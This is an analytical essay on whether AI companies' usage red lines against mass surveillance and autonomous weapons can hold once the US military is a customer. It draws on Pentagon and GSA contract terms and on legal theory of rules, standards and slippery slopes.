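# Can an AI Lab's Usage Red Lines Stay Stable Once the Military Is a Customer?

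## What a usage red line is and how the Pentagon buys AI

A usage policy sets out what an AI company's customers may and may not do with its models. A company may relax many of these terms for a customer it trusts, but a red line is a use it says it will not allow under any circumstances or at any price. Several developers of the most capable models have drawn red lines around surveillance and weapons, and several now sell to the United States military. Whether these lines hold depends partly on their form. A flat prohibition may resist gradual erosion better than a limit that company and customer judge case by case, or the company may abandon it the first time it hurts its business.

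Until recently the answer mattered little. Claude was, by public accounts, the first large language model inside US classified systems. Its developer, Anthropic, put it on a platform of the defence contractor Palantir in late 2024, according to Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic kept two prohibitions that went further than the law, and in February the administration designated the company a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of federal contracting, according to Toh and Mullins (2026) in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*. Other companies have since agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified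 networks.

### The two contested uses

Mass domestic surveillance is the bulk collection or analysis of information about people in the United States without particular suspects in mind. Lawyers can dispute nearly every word of that definition. After Edward Snowden's disclosures, the US government defended its bulk collection of phone metadata (who called whom, when and for how long) by arguing that such records did not have the same privacy protection as the conversations themselves. That debate concerned human analysts searching records, but a language model can go through all the records, map who knows whom and flag people of interest. Peter Asaro, who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told Scientific American that any mass data collection an AI looks at is, in some sense, mass surveillance. If he is right, the Pentagon could hardly use a model on any large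 dataset about Americans, whereas the old argument about metadata would allow it to use one on a great many of them.

A fully autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without human supervision. This definition is clearer, but it excludes systems that are nearly autonomous. Asaro gives the example of Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli military systems that have reportedly used AI to generate very long lists of targets for a human operator to approve before a strike. Neither counts as fully autonomous because a person still decides, even though the AI has done most of the selection. A company's model could therefore propose every name on such a list without violating the company's ban on autonomous weapons.

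### Where a limit can sit

The obvious way for a lab to set a limit is through a contract in which the customer promises not to use the model for some purpose. The promise works only if someone notices a breach and has a remedy for it.

A company can also train the model to refuse by rewarding it for declining certain requests. This behavior is stored in the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so it is present wherever the model is used. Unlike a contract, a refusal works at the moment of use. But the model has only the information a user gives it. A request to match two lists of phone numbers looks the same whether the lists come from a fraud inquiry or from a sweep of an entire city.

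The company can also train a version for one customer that refuses fewer requests. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models, though tuning can serve many purposes besides reducing refusals. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* offers more direct evidence of what the customer wants, drawing on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. Two of the documents indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model would refuse military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI replied that these were drafts, released by mistake, and that the final contract contains no such provision.

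Finally, the supplier can monitor the traffic between users and the model with classifiers, which are smaller programs that flag or block forbidden requests. Its staff investigate what the classifiers catch and can cut the customer off if they find misuse. Only monitoring can reveal a pattern across thousands of requests that each look harmless.

When a model moves onto a classified network, the contract and the trained refusals still apply, but monitoring is in doubt because the prompts and answers are secret and the supplier sees them only if the Pentagon allows it. OpenAI says it negotiated for this access. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports the company's account that the model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI keeps control of its "safety stack", and staff with security clearances stay involved. Outsiders cannot check how much oversight this provides. The government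 blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of an amended OpenAI contract of February 27, 2026 before releasing it. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received on Google and xAI, but the government had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks.

A supplier may know little about how the military uses its tools. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

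A developer also loses some control over the contract when its model is built into another contractor's product. Claude reached many military users through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which used it to generate proposed targets during the Iran campaign, according to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites. In such cases, a separate commercial agreement between the developer and the integrator, with different rights and leverage, may govern how soldiers use the model, rather than the developer's own agreement with the government. The model keeps its trained refusals, but the integrator writes the instructions and selects the data it receives, and so has considerable influence over when it refuses.

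### The prototype agreements of July 2025

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of 200 million dollars. The government may spend up to that ceiling but has not promised to. The stated purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows" across a range of missions (CDAO, 2025). These are systems that carry out tasks in several steps on their own. The same announcement lists other ways military staff were already using commercial models, including Palantir's Maven and an Army workspace built on the Ask Sage platform. The military could therefore use one company's model under several sets of terms at once.

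The contract papers describe something more like a joint project than a sale of software. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They also agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, forecast the risks of their own future models and join in simulated exercises, and the Pentagon could brief them on missions and threats. Later amendments added deliverables, whose descriptions the government redacted. According to The Intercept, the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon came while they were negotiating one such amendment. When an agreement grows by amendment, each amendment reopens the question of limits, and by then the supplier has more revenue and staff time tied up in the customer than it had at the start.

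Anthropic's award was a two-year "other transaction" agreement, and Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, notes that much of the reporting suggests the other deals took the same form. Ordinary federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which supplies standard clauses and a process for settling disputes. Congress lets the Pentagon use other transactions outside that regulation, largely to attract companies that would not accept those rules. These agreements are faster and more flexible, but they lack the regulation's defaults, so they contain only the protections the parties negotiate.

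Suppose the Pentagon used a model in a way the supplier believed the agreement forbade. Under an ordinary contract, the supplier would normally have to keep performing while it pursued a claim under the Contract Disputes Act. A decision might come months or years later, and the remedy would usually be money. The government can also direct changes to the work or end the contract for its own convenience. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to other transactions, though the parties may choose to copy its procedures into their agreement.

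Neither route lets a supplier stop a use while it is happening. The remaining option is termination, which Tillipman points out is a poor tool because it withdraws the whole technology, and only after the conduct has occurred. Termination may not even be available. According to the Washington Post, the administration was prepared to use "government powers" to keep Claude until it had a replacement if Anthropic told the military to stop using it. This is a serious weakness for a red line, because even if the company writes an unqualified prohibition, its legal remedy comes only after the prohibited use.

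### "Any lawful use"

Hegseth's strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026 is mostly about speed (Department of War, 2026). It launches seven showcase projects, calls for new models to reach the troops within 30 days of their public release, and sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with power to waive requirements not set by statute. On the fifth of its six pages, under a heading about "responsible AI", Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must "utilize models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary in charge of acquisition 180 days, until July 8, 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. In a speech three days after issuing the memorandum, quoted by LexBlog, Hegseth defined responsible AI as truthful systems "employed securely and within the laws governing the activities of the department".

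An "any lawful use" clause lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, removing any further restrictions the supplier has added. Tillipman reads the memorandum as covering more than contract wording, since a model trained to refuse a lawful request, or a classifier that blocks one, also constrains lawful use. The published terms do not settle whether the clause or the supplier's safety system prevails when the system blocks a use the clause permits. The same paragraph of the memorandum told buyers to avoid models with ideological "tuning", and the Pentagon's contracting policy office issued guidance on that subject in October 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

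Civilian agencies nearly adopted a similar term. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, published a draft clause in March 2026. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would also have limited the other two layers. The draft prohibited the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but did not require the supplier to retrain the model. "Eyes off" rules would have allowed people to review government data only as strictly necessary to run the service or respond to incidents, leaving the supplier little room to look for misuse.

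After industry objected, GSA's June revision restricted the licence to the purposes and scope of work in each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", a change that operates as policy until the agency rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory on October 19, 2026. The formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment, has no date yet. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) does not report a return of the lawful-purpose licence among the changes.

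The final clause still gives the government considerable power over suppliers. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), it overrides conflicting supplier policies and terms of service, which usually contain the usage policies. This matters less now that the sweeping licence has gone, because the clause and a usage policy are less likely to conflict. The government may also suspend its use of a model at any time. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the shorter text but thought its remaining language on accuracy and objectivity left an official some room to "attempt to force the hand of a vendor".

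The Pentagon did not retreat in the same way. On May 1, 2026 it announced agreements to deploy AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: SpaceX (the parent of xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The networks handle secret data and the most highly classified systems. The announcement does not reproduce the contracts, so the public cannot tell whether "lawful operational use" stands for the same language in all of them. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) cites a Pentagon spokesperson as saying that some of the companies were still finalising details that day.

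The eight companies do not all sell the same thing. Amazon and Oracle mainly provide computing infrastructure, while Reflection, a startup, makes what DW calls powerful open-source AI. Anyone who holds an open model's weights can run it without the developer's servers and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The supplier can't monitor how the model is used unless the customer agrees, and its red line is only as strong as the licence.

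### The Pentagon's case for the clause

The clause reflects an argument about who should decide how the military uses AI. Voters elect the president and Congress, Congress makes the laws that bind the armed forces, and courts can rule on whether the executive has followed them, whereas a software company answers to its owners. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has argued in remarks quoted by Toh and Mullins that the US military's rules and policies cannot rest with one company. That argument has force whatever one thinks of this administration, because a company that can forbid surveillance today could forbid something else tomorrow for worse reasons, and voters could not remove it.

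A senior official told Axios that Anthropic's two restrictions had considerable grey areas and that the Pentagon could not workably negotiate individual uses with a supplier, Scientific American reports. A supplier that can enforce its own limits might also switch off a system during an operation. Tillipman thinks the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms, which define their limits by existing law, because they removed this risk. The Pentagon also argued that Anthropic should allow every lawful use because the Pentagon follows all legal requirements and would not engage in either of the contested activities, according to GovCon Wire.

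That last reply is the weakest. A customer that doesn't intend to do either thing gives up little by promising so in writing, unless it expects to disagree later about what the promise covers. The democratic argument is much better, but it shows only that a vendor should not write military policy, not that the Pentagon should judge its own legal limits. The clause lets the Pentagon do that at the moment of use, and a court might not rule for years. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to answer these questions, and thinks contracts are the wrong way for either side to settle them.

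The argument also loses force as the number of suppliers grows. When only one company's model is on the classified networks, its usage policy works rather like a veto. If eight companies are competing for the work, the military can buy from another supplier, and the company that refused a use loses the sale. Michael made the same point in May, when he told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", as Breaking Defense reported. Each supplier that accepts the clause also makes it harder for the next one to refuse.

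### Three ways a limit can erode

The plainest form of erosion is a change of text, in which the company deletes the written limit, narrows it or adds exceptions. Anyone can spot this in a public usage policy by comparing the old version with the new. Contracts are harder to check, and the public can read parts of the July 2025 agreements only because a news organisation sued for them.

A change of interpretation leaves the wording the same, but the parties take it to cover less. For example, a ban on "surveillance" might stop covering the analysis of location records that an agency has bought from a data broker. This can happen without anyone signing anything. An "any lawful use" clause is especially open to reinterpretation because a new legal opinion inside the government can widen what the clause permits.

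In a lapse of enforcement, the wording and meaning of a red line stay the same, but the company misses breaches or doesn't act on them. It may have lost the ability to monitor use when the model moved to a classified network, or it may see the breaches and decide that the customer is too important to confront. Outsiders can't easily tell these two cases apart, and both look the same as full compliance.

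## Rules and standards: what legal theory says about which holds better

How a company words a limit affects how that limit can erode. Lawyers have argued for decades over whether to write limits precisely, as rules, or leave them open, as standards. A speed limit of 100 kilometres per hour is a rule. Its author has fixed the content in advance, so applying it requires knowing only the car's speed. "Drive reasonably" is a standard, a general aim whose content somebody has to settle when a case arises. Drivers guess what is reasonable in heavy rain, a police officer forms a view, and a judge may later disagree with all of them.

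Kathleen Sullivan's *The Justices of Rules and Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by what a decision-maker has to do. A rule requires a set response to particular facts, while a standard requires the decision-maker to apply the purpose behind the limit directly to the case. Most limits fall somewhere in between. Michael Coenen's *Rules Against Rulification* (2014) uses the example of a sign at an amusement ride. "At least five feet tall" is a rule and "mature enough" is a standard. "Approximately five feet tall" has something of both, and Coenen sees little to gain from classifying it as one or the other. Case-by-case review is even looser than "mature enough", because the operator would decide about each child without any stated test.

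### What each form costs

Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice as a question of when to work out what a limit requires. Whoever writes a rule does that work at the start. A standard is easier to write, but each time it comes up, people have to predict how it will apply to them, and an adjudicator later has to decide. Because people can find out more easily what a rule requires, they are more likely to act on it than on a standard that gets its content only after they have acted.

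Let D be the cost of drafting a limit, A the cost of applying it to one case (counting the work on both sides), and n the number of cases. If a standard costs more to apply than a rule, the rule is cheaper overall when

D(rule) + n × A(rule) < D(standard) + n × A(standard)

or, rearranged, when

n > [D(rule) − D(standard)] ÷ [A(standard) − A(rule)]

Suppose a hypothetical AI lab would spend 300,000 dollars on lawyers and engineers to write a precise rule about surveillance, but only 20,000 to write a standard that customers must use the model "appropriately". Checking a request costs 500 dollars under the rule and 7,500 under the standard. The rule costs 280,000 dollars more to write but saves 7,000 per request, so it pays for itself after 40 requests. For 10 requests, the lab would spend 305,000 dollars in total with the rule and 95,000 with the standard. For 400, it would spend 500,000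 with the rule and just over 3 million with the standard.

For a rule to be cheaper, the requests also have to be alike. If those 400 requests were of 50 different kinds, and each kind needed its own provision at $75,000, drafting alone would cost $3.75 million and the standard would again be cheaper. Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when its content is decided. A limit with twenty exceptions would still be a rule if the lab settled all twenty in advance.

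Whether a rule or a standard works better depends on what counts as a case. A standard looks sensible if each contract is a case, because a lab signs only a handful with the military. But a model working under one of those contracts may answer thousands of prompts a day. Nobody can deliberate over each of them, so whoever trains the refusals and sets up the classifiers has to decide most of the answers beforehand.

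### Why a rule must sometimes give the wrong answer

*Playing by the Rules* (1991), by the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, offers an explanation of why a rule would stand up to pressure, which cost does not explain. Schauer returned to it in a 2005 lecture to prosecutors at the International Criminal Court, *Rule-Based Decision-Making in the Development of Legal Institutions in Political Environments*. Every rule has a purpose, which for a speed limit is mainly safety. A limit of 120 kilometres per hour on the motorway from Rome to Naples is based on a generalisation about average drivers in average cars and conditions, yet it applies to every driver in all conditions. Schauer calls such a rule over-inclusive because it also restricts a skilled driver who could safely do 140 on a dry, empty Sunday morning. The limit is also under-inclusive, since a poor driver may be dangerous at 120.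 Schauer thinks over-inclusion is far more common.

The police will fine a skilled driver for speeding even if they were driving safely, and in Schauer's view, this makes the speed limit a rule. If officers let off everyone who was driving safely, the limit would really just mean "drive safely." Schauer calls this property entrenchment, meaning that people follow the rule even when its purpose would favor doing something else. He notes that South Africa's constitution gives the authorities 48 hours to bring a suspect to open court and state the charges. If they take 49 hours, the suspect goes free, even if the extra hour did no harm.

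Wording alone cannot entrench a rule, because entrenchment depends on how people treat the words. Schauer's *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) describes a rule as a status or relationship rather than a thing. The same line in a usage policy could be a rule at one company and a rule of thumb at another, and outsiders would learn which only when following it led to a result the company disliked. Judith Wagner DeCew, reviewing the book, points out that Schauer does not regard over- and under-inclusive rules as defective. When a counterexample turns up, the people applying such a rule can either hold to it or revise it.

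A lab with a red line should therefore expect to refuse some uses that it would consider harmless or even good. For example, the military might want to run a model over an entire city's phone records to find a kidnapped child. Refusing looks perverse if one considers only that case, but a lab that waives its ban on mass surveillance for it is treating the ban as a guideline, even if it publicly calls it a red line.

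One of Schauer's footnotes gives a reason to accept such results. Someone might believe that all torture is wrong except the torture of torturers, and still adopt a flat ban because it would better prevent the torture they object to. Similarly, a lab could ban all bulk analysis of personal data, even if it saw nothing wrong with some of it, because it doesn't trust whoever would apply the exceptions.

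Under a softer position, which Schauer calls "rule-sensitive particularism", the decision-maker judges each case on its merits but counts the value of having a rule among them. I suspect many executives would find this approach natural, but it gives a rule weak protection. The harm that one exception does to a rule is small and hard to see, while the loss from refusing an important customer is large and immediate, so the decision-maker will usually grant the exception.

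### Fairness, predictability and deliberation

In the debate Sullivan surveyed, rules and standards each have some claim to fairness, predictability and deliberation. As Coenen summarizes the usual trade-off, rules give courts uniformity, predictability and easier decisions, but they are rigid and can produce outcomes that look arbitrary. Standards allow for nuance and careful thought about each case, but they take more work to apply and leave people unsure how the law applies to them.

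A rule promotes fairness by applying to everyone alike and leaving little room for favouritism. The Critical Legal Studies scholar Duncan Kennedy objected that a bad man can also learn from it exactly how much he can get away with. Carol Rose's essay "Crystals and Mud in Property Law" (1988, reprinted in *Property and Persuasion*, 1994) discusses his argument. A ban on fully autonomous weapons is open to this objection, because a military could comply by having a person quickly approve each target. A standard such as "meaningful human control" would at least give someone grounds to object to such quick approvals.

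Predictability helps people plan. The judge and scholar Frank Easterbrook, whom Rose also discusses, thinks courts should ask how they want people to behave at the start of a deal, before anyone knows how it will turn out. On this view, a customer that has signed a clear limit should keep to it, and can build other tools for the uses it has given up. Schauer thinks advocates of rules often overstate the argument from certainty, and prefers to ask whom a rule empowers.

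The best argument for standards is that they require deliberation. Laurence Tribe argued against Easterbrook that judges' decisions both help people make rational plans and express what kind of society those people live in. A lab that has to discuss each military request might likewise learn something about what it is willing to support. But an open decision also attracts people who want to influence it. Economists call this rent-seeking, and they usually worry about it in legislators, who can sell the same favour repeatedly if the matter is never settled. A lab that reviews requests case by case gives its largest customer a reason to lobby it every time.

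Property lawyers also like clear rules because they make rights easy to sell, which should worry a lab. Thomas Merrill, in work that Rose describes, argues that the law tends to use hard rules where two parties can easily find each other and strike a deal, as with trespass. If I want to cross your land, I have to ask you, and you can name a price. A lab and the Pentagon can also find each other easily. A precise red line shows the Pentagon exactly what it needs to buy, and the people the line protects take no part in the negotiation.

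### How each form turns into the other

Rose's main subject is the instability of hard rules, which she calls "crystals". Her history of mortgages begins with a very hard rule, under which an English borrower conveyed land to the lender and lost it for good by failing to repay on an agreed day, whatever the excuse. By the seventeenth century courts of equity had begun to intervene, and in the eighteenth they regularly gave late borrowers more time. Lenders responded by having borrowers sign away this protection in advance, but in 1878 the US Supreme Court held that borrowers could not do so. Sellers could also avoid the protection by letting buyers pay for land in instalments and transferring title only after full payment. California's courts enforced such contracts to the letter in the 1890s, but were changing their minds by the 1960s and came to treat them as mortgages in disguise.

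Land registration followed a similar course. Early American statutes gave disputed land to whichever buyer registered first, so that anyone could rely on the register. Then courts and legislatures began to deny the land to buyers who registered first but knew about an earlier, unregistered sale, and later to buyers who merely should have known. In one case, someone with an unregistered claim had been shovelling manure onto the land, and the court held that the later buyer should have asked where the manure came from.

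Each of these exceptions was a response to a real injustice. Rose says that "ninnies, hard-luck cases, and the occasional scoundrels" keep turning up, and judges who meet them find it hard to apply a rule that ruins a fool or rewards a cheat. Much of the change came through interpretation, as courts read exceptions into terms that contained none. She doubts that a wiser or more virtuous choice of rules would end the cycle. Her examples can't show how often hard rules give way, since she chose areas of law where they had. They do show that a rule can give way despite clear wording and strong commercial reasons for keeping it.

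Standards can also turn into rules. Suppose the operator of Coenen's amusement ride turns away a twelve-year-old as too immature and then admits a similar child of thirteen. If those decisions bind later operators, "mature enough" has begun to turn into an age limit. When another operator bars a child for cutting in line, the standard gains a second fixed test. Coenen calls this rulification and considers it a natural result of following precedent. In *The Tyranny of Choice and the Rulification of Standards* (2005), Schauer placed more weight on deliberate efforts. Judges who face an open question often make up a test with three or four parts, or borrow a rule from elsewhere, because they would rather not decide from scratch.

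Coenen argues that lower courts can more easily justify hardening a standard than softening a rule. A court that makes a standard more precise adds detail the higher court left out, whereas one that adds a soft exception to a rule has to explain why it isn't contradicting that court. Rules therefore get some protection, but it depends on the court hierarchy. A higher court can also stop standards from hardening. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a checklist that Florida's highest court had drawn up for deciding when a drug-sniffing dog's alert justified a search. It wanted judges to weigh all the circumstances instead.

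No higher court supervises how a lab and its customer apply the wording from day to day. They usually don't publish their decisions either, so outsiders cannot cite an earlier refusal against a later approval. If a standard does become more fixed between them, it may settle on whatever the lab allowed first. A lab that once approved the analysis of purchased location data as "appropriate" will find it difficult to refuse the next such request.

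### When the customer is the judge

In most of this theory, courts apply the limits, and the economic model works best if they are trying to get the answer right. Legal scholars recognise that judges also have political views. Tiller, Jacobi and Cross argue in *A Positive Political Theory of Rules and Standards* that neither form is always better, and that the choice depends partly on the political leanings of the higher and lower courts. Schauer's lecture makes a related point about trust, which is that discretion seems most attractive when decision-makers share values, background and skills. English common law gave judges wide discretion at a time when people widely trusted them to find the best solution. Detailed legislation became more common as people realised that judges disagreed and did not represent every part of the population.

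On a classified network, the customer may do most of the judging itself about what counts as "appropriate use". A neutral judge would make mistakes in both directions, but an official with a mission to complete will tend to err towards permission, even in good faith. The lab will not learn of the error if it cannot see the prompts. Schauer cites research showing that people systematically overrate their own judgement. For example, simple statistical factors predict which past offenders will be dangerous better than interviews by trained clinicians do.

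The lab's own accounts would not show this problem. In the earlier example with 400 requests, a customer that does all the judging reduces the lab's cost per request from 7,500 dollars to nothing. The standard then seems to cost only the 20,000 dollars that the lab spent on drafting. But if the lab would have refused one request in twenty, and would have paid 100,000 dollars to prevent each of those 20 uses, the standard causes harm that the lab itself would value at 2 million dollars.

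A rule avoids that harm only if the customer obeys it. Under either a rule or a standard, the customer determines the facts, and a lab that cannot see them relies on the customer's honesty. I think a rule still helps. A government lawyer can more easily tell a superior that a plan breaks a numerical limit than that it is "inappropriate". An inspector or a whistleblower also needs less evidence to show a breach. Under a standard, even a complete leak of the records might only start an argument about what the words meant.

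Secrecy also skews the complaints that reach the lab. When a flat ban blocks a worthwhile operation, the customer knows and can show the lab the harm. But if a loose standard permits an abusive search, the people whose records the military searched will probably never find out. The courts Rose describes softened hard rules because the people those rules hurt appeared before them. A lab with a classified customer hears only the customer's side, which is mostly about the harm done by refusing.

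The lab is not a good judge either. It knows less than the military about the operation, has its own commercial interests, and may overrate its judgement just as badly. Schauer remarks that rules tend to appeal more to those who impose them than to those who have to follow them. A lab may want a firm rule for the Pentagon while staying free to rewrite its own usage policy. But if neither party is neutral and only one can see the facts, it is safer to settle more of what a red line means before the work begins than to leave it to that party.

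### Three questions to ask of a clause

Whether a clause works as a rule or a standard depends on who decides what it means, when they decide, and on what facts, so the clause's grammar is a poor guide.

| Clause | Who decides what it means | When | On what facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "120 kilometres per hour" | The authority that sets the limit | Before anyone drives | The car's speed |
| "Drive reasonably" | A police officer, then perhaps a judge | After the driver has acted | Road, weather, traffic, car and driver |
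| "Any lawful use" | Government lawyers, then perhaps a court | Often when a new use comes up | The planned use and the current reading of the law |
| "No mass surveillance of Americans" | On a classified network, mainly the customer | When someone wants to use a particular dataset | Whose data it is, how much there is, and the purpose |

"No mass surveillance of Americans" is worded as a rule, with no exceptions, but it works as a standard if the contract doesn't define its terms. "Mass" has no numerical threshold, "surveillance" may not cover purchased records, and "Americans" could mean citizens anywhere or everyone living in the country. Someone then has to define these words when a dataset arrives, and on a classified network that will probably be an official who wants to use it. The customer can therefore narrow the prohibition by reinterpreting it.

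A lab could write something closer to a rule: "The model may not search or match records about more than 1,000 people in the United States unless a court has approved the search." The parties would settle the clause's meaning when they signed, and applying it would require only counting the people and checking for a court order. But the clause would also stop the Army from using the model to check its own payroll, and an analyst could get around it by searching 999 people at a time.

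The lab could exempt payroll and add up the batches over a month. The clause would be longer and harder to write, but it would still be a rule. The court's role would bring back some discretion, because judges decide whether searches are reasonable, but at least the judge would not be the customer. Someone would still have to do the counting, and on a classified network the customer may hold the only logs.

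## How limits erode step by step: mechanisms and experiments

### Telling a slope from the fear of one

A slippery slope argument grants that a proposed step is acceptable but opposes it because of where it may lead. Schauer's *Slippery Slopes* (1985) gives the argument a strict form, calling the proposed step the "instant case" and the feared result the "danger case". The two must differ enough that people can tell them apart in words, and accepting the first must make the second more likely. If a lab is deciding whether its model may translate messages the military intercepted abroad, the danger case might be the same model sifting Americans' messages at home.

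Several other objections look like this one. Someone might think that translating intercepts is wrong in itself, whatever it leads to. Or the lab's reason for approving the translation might be too broad. If the reason is that "the intelligence is useful", the lab has in effect already approved the domestic sifting, which is useful too. Mayo's *The Role Of Slippery Slope Arguments In Public Policy Debates* explains that Schauer also set apart objections about authority. An appeals court that approves a jury of six also claims the power to decide how large juries should be. Mayo doubts that this is a separate kind of argument, because people mostly resist handing over authority for fear of what its new holder will decide. For example, a parent who lets a small child pick a candy bar at the checkout may find that the child now expects to choose every time.

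Mayo uses "slope" only for cases with intermediate steps between top and bottom, and calls a single drop a "cliff." An "any lawful use" clause is closer to a cliff, because the supplier gives up its say over later uses when it signs and the customer needs no further concessions.

How much a real slope should count depends on four quantities. Let V be the value of accepting the step, H the harm of the danger case, p₁ the chance of the danger case if the lab accepts the step, and p₀ the chance if it refuses. The slope is a sufficient reason to refuse when

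(p₁ − p₀) × H > V

If the step is worth 10 million dollars to a lab and the danger case would cause harm that the lab values at 200 million, refusing makes sense only if the step raises the risk by more than five percentage points. A rise from 30 to 33 per cent would not be enough, but a rise from 30 to 40 would.

People who make slippery slope arguments often give only p₁. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, quotes Schauer's warning that many such claims are exaggerated and that anyone who makes one should support it with evidence. The blog adds that when one law follows another, the first may not have caused the second, because the same motives may have produced both. Its example is the fear that a requirement to buy health insurance would lead to a requirement to buy broccoli. Similarly, a lab that accepts two bad contract terms a year apart may have needed the revenue both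 times, in which case refusing the first term would not have prevented the second.

LaFollette complains in *Living on a Slippery Slope* that slippery slope arguments sway people even when the details are vague or missing. Enoch (2001) argues in *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* that if people are as bad at holding to distinctions as these arguments assume, they will also be bad at telling good slippery slope arguments from bad ones, and should perhaps give them up altogether. That conclusion seems too strong, because people can check a claim that names the process leading from one step to the next, which they can't do with a bare prediction of decline.

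### Cheaper next steps and preferences with two peaks

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh gives the fullest catalogue of such processes in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He counts as a slope any situation where decision A, which you may like, materially raises the chance that others will bring about decision B, which you oppose. Because others can bring about B, a sensible person may be unable to simply stop at A, contrary to a common reply to slippery slope arguments. At an AI lab, for example, different people may approve the first military contract and negotiate the fourth.

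The simplest mechanism is that one step makes the next easier to carry out. If a government registers guns, it acquires a list of owners' addresses, which may also give a judge grounds to issue search warrants if guns are later banned. Confiscation becomes easier even though nobody has changed their mind about it. A first step can also supply equipment or experience. A lab that has obtained security clearances and connected its model to a classified database has already done much of the work needed for whatever the customer asks for next.

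In Volokh's hypothetical example about street cameras, 20 per cent of voters oppose cameras on principle, 20 per cent want limited cameras (tapes wiped daily, no face recognition), and 60 per cent want full surveillance, with archives and face recognition. Thirty per cent of the second and third groups think any cameras cost too much. Any change needs 55 per cent of the vote.

| Share of voters | Order of preference at the start | Vote for limited cameras? | Later vote for full surveillance? |
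|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | None, limited, full | No | No |
| 18% | None, full, limited | No | Yes |
| 14% | Limited, none, full | Yes | No |
| 42% | Full, limited, none | Yes | Yes |
| **In favour** | | **56%** | **60%** |

A direct vote on full surveillance would fail with 42 per cent support, but a vote on limited cameras passes with 56 per cent. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the 18 per cent who objected only to the price decide that it might as well get its money's worth, and full surveillance passes with 60 per cent. The 14 per cent who wanted only limited cameras have, by voting for them, helped bring about the result they like least.

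The 18 per cent cause the slide because their preferences have two peaks, meaning they prefer either extreme to the middle. Most people's preferences have a single peak, so they like an option less the further it is from their favourite. If all the voters had been like that, the moderates could have joined one side to bring in cameras and then the other to block any further step. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2003) gives a starker case, in which one majority of 51 per cent adopts generous welfare and a different 51 per cent then restricts immigration to protect it. In that example, 98 per cent would rather have had neither policy than both.

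Case-by-case review of military requests is a middle position between refusing them all and allowing anything lawful. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, Volokh argues that a middle position can collapse merely because it is burdensome to run. The US Supreme Court once came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because judges found the test so hard to apply. Staff who have to study every military request may likewise come to prefer one of the extremes, and only allowing anything lawful keeps the contract.

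Volokh's remedy is to block B before adopting A. A constitutional right can block B, or a city can buy cameras that don't work with face recognition software. This can also help supporters of A, because people who fear B no longer have to vote against A. Similarly, a lab could agree to military work but decline to build any connection to databases about people in the United States. The customer could build the connection itself, but would have to pay for it.

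### Attitudes, attention and power

Existing rules can also change the views of the people who decide. Voters who know little about a subject often take the current law as evidence of what is right. Someone who has never studied peyote, for example, may reasonably suppose that Congress banned it because it is dangerous. Volokh cites a survey in which support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43 to 57 per cent when interviewers told people that Congress had enacted them. He expects the effect to be strongest where people have no firm views, trust the institution and find the question complicated, though he calls these conjectures unproven. If he is right, replacing a simple principle with a complicated one makes later slippage easier. New employees at a lab that already approves surveillance work through an elaborate review process have some reason to assume that experts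 thought the policy through.

Attitudes may also change for the better. People who dislike the idea of a market in human organs might see a small one work well and reasonably change their minds. But what they conclude depends on who reports the results. Volokh warns that a policy's backers often play a leading part in evaluating it, and on a classified network the military customer does nearly all the reporting.

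Small changes also escape attention. Few Americans own a .50-calibre rifle, so a ban on them would interest few people, and journalists would rather cover something new than the sixth step in a series. Someone who fights every step also risks looking like a fanatic. People may therefore let through, one at a time, changes they would have fought as a package. Volokh concedes that small steps can also backfire. A government that wants to raise a tax from 20 to 40 per cent may do better to raise it all at once than in ten two-point steps, if its opponents resist every increase equally hard.

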